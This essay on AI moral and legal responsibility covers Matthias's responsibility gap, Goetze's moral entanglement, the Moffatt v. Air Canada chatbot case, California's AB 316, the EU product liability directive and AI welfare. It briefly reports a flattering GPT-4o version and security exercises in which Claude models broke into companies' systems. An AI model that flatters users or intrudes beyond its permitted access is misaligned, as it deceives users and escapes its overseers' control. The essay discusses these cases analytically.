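With an ordinary machine, he says, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because a user who has read it knows what the machine will do. A candle needs no printed manual, since everyone knows how candles work. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that.

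Matthias then argues that nobody has this kind of control over a machine that learns. The author of a conventional program can find and correct any mistake in it, but the makers of a neural network can't find its mistakes by reading its parameters, so they can only test it. A system that keeps learning while people use it is even harder to control. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

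In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own parameters since installation, so it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

Matthias's last premise is that we can't do without such machines, because simpler programs can't handle the same tasks. He concludes that we have to choose between blaming people for things they couldn't control, which would be unjust, and accepting that no one is to blame for some harms. He calls this the responsibility gap. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, but concluded that armies shouldn't use them.

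The argument fits lifts better than it fits chatbots. A lift that keeps learning may behave differently on Friday than it did in Monday's test, whereas developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release. They still can't test every question users might ask, so Matthias is largely right that they can't predict how the model will behave. He is less convincing when he argues that they can't control it. OpenAI could not control what the flattering version of GPT-4o wrote to each user, but it withdrew that version.

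### Answering for the decision to release

Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking can't predict which passer-by they will hit. We blame them anyway, because they knew what sort of thing could happen. In the same way, a company that knowingly releases an unpredictable system isn't excused just because it didn't foresee a particular harm.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for the family at the hospital, because they want to know whether anyone should have acted differently.

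*The risks of autonomous machines* goes further and argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, the real problem is machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable. This is a sensible way to look at the security exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Nobody could have predicted exactly what the models would do, but people had left the internet connection open.

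Blame is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. If they also explain this limitation to the clinics, and a healthy patient receives a false diagnosis and sells the family farm to pay for treatment, I don't think anyone is to blame.

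But having nobody to blame may not be a problem. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. I think this is right about blame, but it doesn't help the patient who has sold the farm. Even if nobody is at fault, someone may still owe the patient an explanation, an apology or money.

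### Responsibility without fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that developers can owe these things even when they have done nothing wrong. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they didn't understand what it is to be a parent.

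Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. It arises when we can't say clearly where one person's agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. The parents' past decisions helped to make the child who poured the gravy. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child without being at fault. The driver is entangled in a similar way with their own past actions.

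Developers are entangled with the systems they train, because they choose the data and the reward and decide when training has succeeded. When a system causes harm, Goetze thinks developers should apologise, compensate the victims where possible, explain what happened and change the system. They also deserve some credit when the system does good, much as parents can be proud of their children.

Some philosophers would rather fill the gap with strict liability, a legal rule that makes people pay for certain harms even if they weren't at fault. Goetze objects that a rule about who pays doesn't determine how we should judge those people, or whether they owe anyone an apology.

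This is a good description of how a decent developer would behave, but Goetze's account of how strong the duty is seems wrong. Goetze says that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, so parents have a stronger duty to answer for their children than citizens have to answer for their state. An engineer who regards programming as just a job would then owe the patient less than a colleague who considers it part of who they are. The duty should depend instead on how much each of them decided. Most engineers also couldn't afford to buy back a farm, although their employer might be able to.

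### A gap that people would have to choose

Johnson's earlier work traced the actions of computers to their designers and users. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), she argues that a machine's complexity can never create a responsibility gap by itself. In her view, people could decide to use machines that nobody can understand or control and still hold someone responsible for what those machines do. A gap would arise only if they also accepted that nobody was responsible.

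For Johnson, accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. Laws, job descriptions, professional codes and public expectations help to create these obligations. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the users followed them. Different people may have to answer different questions. Having many people involved makes it harder to work out who is accountable, but it doesn't mean that nobody is.

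Johnson was writing about future machines and stressed that nobody could be sure how they would turn out. Companies have since released language models whose workings they can't fully explain, so in effect they have made the first decision. Johnson gives a good reason not to make the second and excuse developers from responsibility. Developers take more care over safety if they expect to answer for the results.

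This doesn't fully answer Matthias, who never doubted that a society could hold somebody responsible for what a machine does, but thought it would be unjust. Whether it is unjust depends on the consequences for whoever is held responsible. It would be wrong to send a careful engineer to prison for what a lift did, but it seems much less wrong to make the company that sold the lift pay for the damage. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference. Many legal cases about machines are only about who should pay for the damage.

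### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page of the website, customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

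In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". This was the tribunal's description of the argument, although many people have heard that Air Canada made the claim itself. The tribunal decided that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its accuracy. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

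Critics such as Rehak worry that companies will use talk of machine agency to avoid responsibility, but it didn't help Air Canada in Moffatt's case. Convincing the tribunal that the chatbot had agency probably wouldn't have helped either, because the airline would ordinarily have been liable if an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong advice over the telephone.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing whether it was a learned system or a set of answers somebody had typed in. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. The facts were also easy, since the airline could have compared the chatbot's answer with its own policy, so the case doesn't show what a court would do about a harm nobody could have foreseen.

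### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 limits how defendants can respond to civil claims that an AI system caused harm. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill passed its final vote in the state Assembly by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the laws in force since 1 January 2026.

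*Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the legislature's own analysis of the bill, acknowledges that the legislature acted before anyone had tested this defence in court. Supporters didn't want to wait decades for judges to settle the matter. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would make companies liable for any harm involving AI, however careful they had been.

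The final text doesn't do that. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* concludes that the law doesn't create strict liability.

The legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian should win a negligence claim whether or not the car "decided" to accelerate, because a reasonable company would have tested for road closures.

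But suppose the company had tested the software thoroughly and the car failed in a way no expert had imagined. California would not let the company argue that the software acted on its own. In a negligence case, though, the company could still use the more important excuse, that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts would say almost exactly the same thing.

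### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closer to filling the gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, injured people must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. In general, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

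Under the old rules, a manufacturer could argue that a defect arose only after the product left its hands. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive removes this defence for defects in software that remains within the manufacturer's control. The directive also treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Matthias also imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. He asked whether anyone could justly be held responsible. Under the directive, the child's family could claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone at the company had been careless. They would still have to show that the robot was defective, but the fact that it had taught itself to gallop would help their case.

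The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. It would not compensate the executive who missed the meeting, Moffatt, or someone who lost money by turning down a job on a chatbot's advice.

Manufacturers also keep the development-risks defence, which frees them from liability if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Countries can restrict this defence under certain conditions. It could bring back part of Matthias's responsibility gap, but I doubt it would work well for the robot dog. A company that builds a robot to change its own way of walking knows the robot may find one that nobody chose, and can test what happens when children are in the room.

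No court has applied the new rules yet, and in some countries they may take effect late, because each member state has to write them into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that ten countries had published draft laws and only Hungary had adopted one. Ireland hadn't published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products too.

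### Liability without a theory of agency

The tribunal, the California legislature and the European Union assigned responsibility without deciding whether an AI system can act for reasons. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website. California accepts that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are, but doesn't let defendants use a system's autonomy as a defense. The EU directive treats an AI system as a product.

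Goetze mentions that owners may have to pay for damage by their livestock, however careful they have been. This kind of liability is much older than computers. Holding an owner liable does not require denying that the cow broke into a neighbour's field because it wanted the grass there.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, take the same approach. They describe some AI systems as having agency to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. But they insist that this does not shift responsibility from people to machines, and point out that employers can be liable when they negligently hire someone who later causes harm.

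A court's decision about who pays for the harm a system causes is not evidence about what the system is. The order against Air Canada over its chatbot doesn't show that chatbots lack aims, just as fining a farmer for damage done by his cows wouldn't show that cows lack them. Finding out whether a learned system has goals of its own requires studying the system itself.

### What we might owe a machine

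Whether something can be responsible is a different question from whether it has moral standing, that is, whether we ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. A newborn baby can't answer for anything, but we owe it a great deal. A court can make a company pay for what it has done, but if the company goes bankrupt, we worry about its staff and customers rather than the company itself. Johnson also notes that something can have moral standing without being responsible for its behaviour.

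Even if Keshet is right that language models can't be responsible for anything, we might still owe them something. But Keshet denies them responsibility on the grounds that nothing means anything to them, and if that is true, it is hard to see what interests they could have.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that AI systems might come to have moral standing either through consciousness or through "robust agency", which is roughly intentional agency, perhaps with the ability to reflect on one's own beliefs and desires. The argument from agency has a moral premise, that robust agency is enough for moral standing, and a factual premise, that some AI systems may soon have it.

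Long, Sebo and colleagues think there is a realistic chance that both premises are true, and that companies should therefore begin to assess their systems and plan how to treat them. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that robust agency is enough for moral standing, and a one-in-four chance that a particular system has it. If the two are independent, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the system has moral standing for this reason. Most people would take some trouble to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of seriously mistreating someone.

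The moral premise is the more controversial of the two. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will finish her novel, then burns the manuscript after her funeral. She never experiences the betrayal, but he still seems to have wronged her by destroying something she cared about. If we can wrong people by frustrating their aims without affecting their experiences, perhaps we could also wrong something that has aims but no experiences.

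Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing AI systems may have desires. On one common theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these systems could therefore be better or worse off even if they aren't conscious.

The obvious objection is that only a conscious being can be wronged. Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a stone has no interests because it can't suffer, so a schoolboy who kicks it along the road does it no harm. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later co-wrote a paper with Long and Sebo, gave a harder case in *Reality+* (2022), where a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious person or five "zombies", which behave just like people but have no experiences. The zombies would seem to have nearly everything that makes people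 robust agents, but Chalmers thought we should save the person.

I find the objection stronger than the argument from the burnt manuscript. The dying friend was conscious when she wanted someone to finish her novel, and nearly everyone else whose aims we think it wrong to frustrate is conscious too, so these cases can't show whether aims matter without consciousness. But the zombie example isn't decisive either. We have never met anything that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing, so our reactions to it may not be reliable.

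Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that work on the welfare of AI systems is premature and dangerous because it will encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious and to campaign for their rights. His worry is reasonable, given how easily people become attached to chatbots, but it isn't evidence about whether a system has interests. Some precautions also have few drawbacks. In 2025, Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly because it was unsure whether the models had any welfare to protect.

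### Speed bumps, clay and bacteria

Causal agency alone is not a reason to hold an artefact responsible or treat it with more respect, though people sometimes draw these conclusions when they hear that artefacts have agency. A speed bump makes cars slow down, but it can't give reasons for delaying an ambulance or learn from the delay. A council that removes the bump has no obligation to it, though the council may owe residents an explanation.

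Clay affects what a potter does, but nothing is good or bad for the clay itself. A visitor who knocks a half-finished jug off the wheel should therefore apologise to the potter, not the clay.

Even having something at stake may not be enough for moral standing. On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, a bacterium is an agent, and some things really are good or bad for it, but hardly anyone thinks we wrong bacteria by washing our hands. Long, Sebo and colleagues can accept that we don't, because a bacterium has no beliefs or desires and so isn't a robust agent.

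A guide dog wants things, and most people think it can feel pain. If it bites a stranger while lunging for food, its owner may have to pay the stranger's medical bills, but the owner still isn't free to starve the dog.
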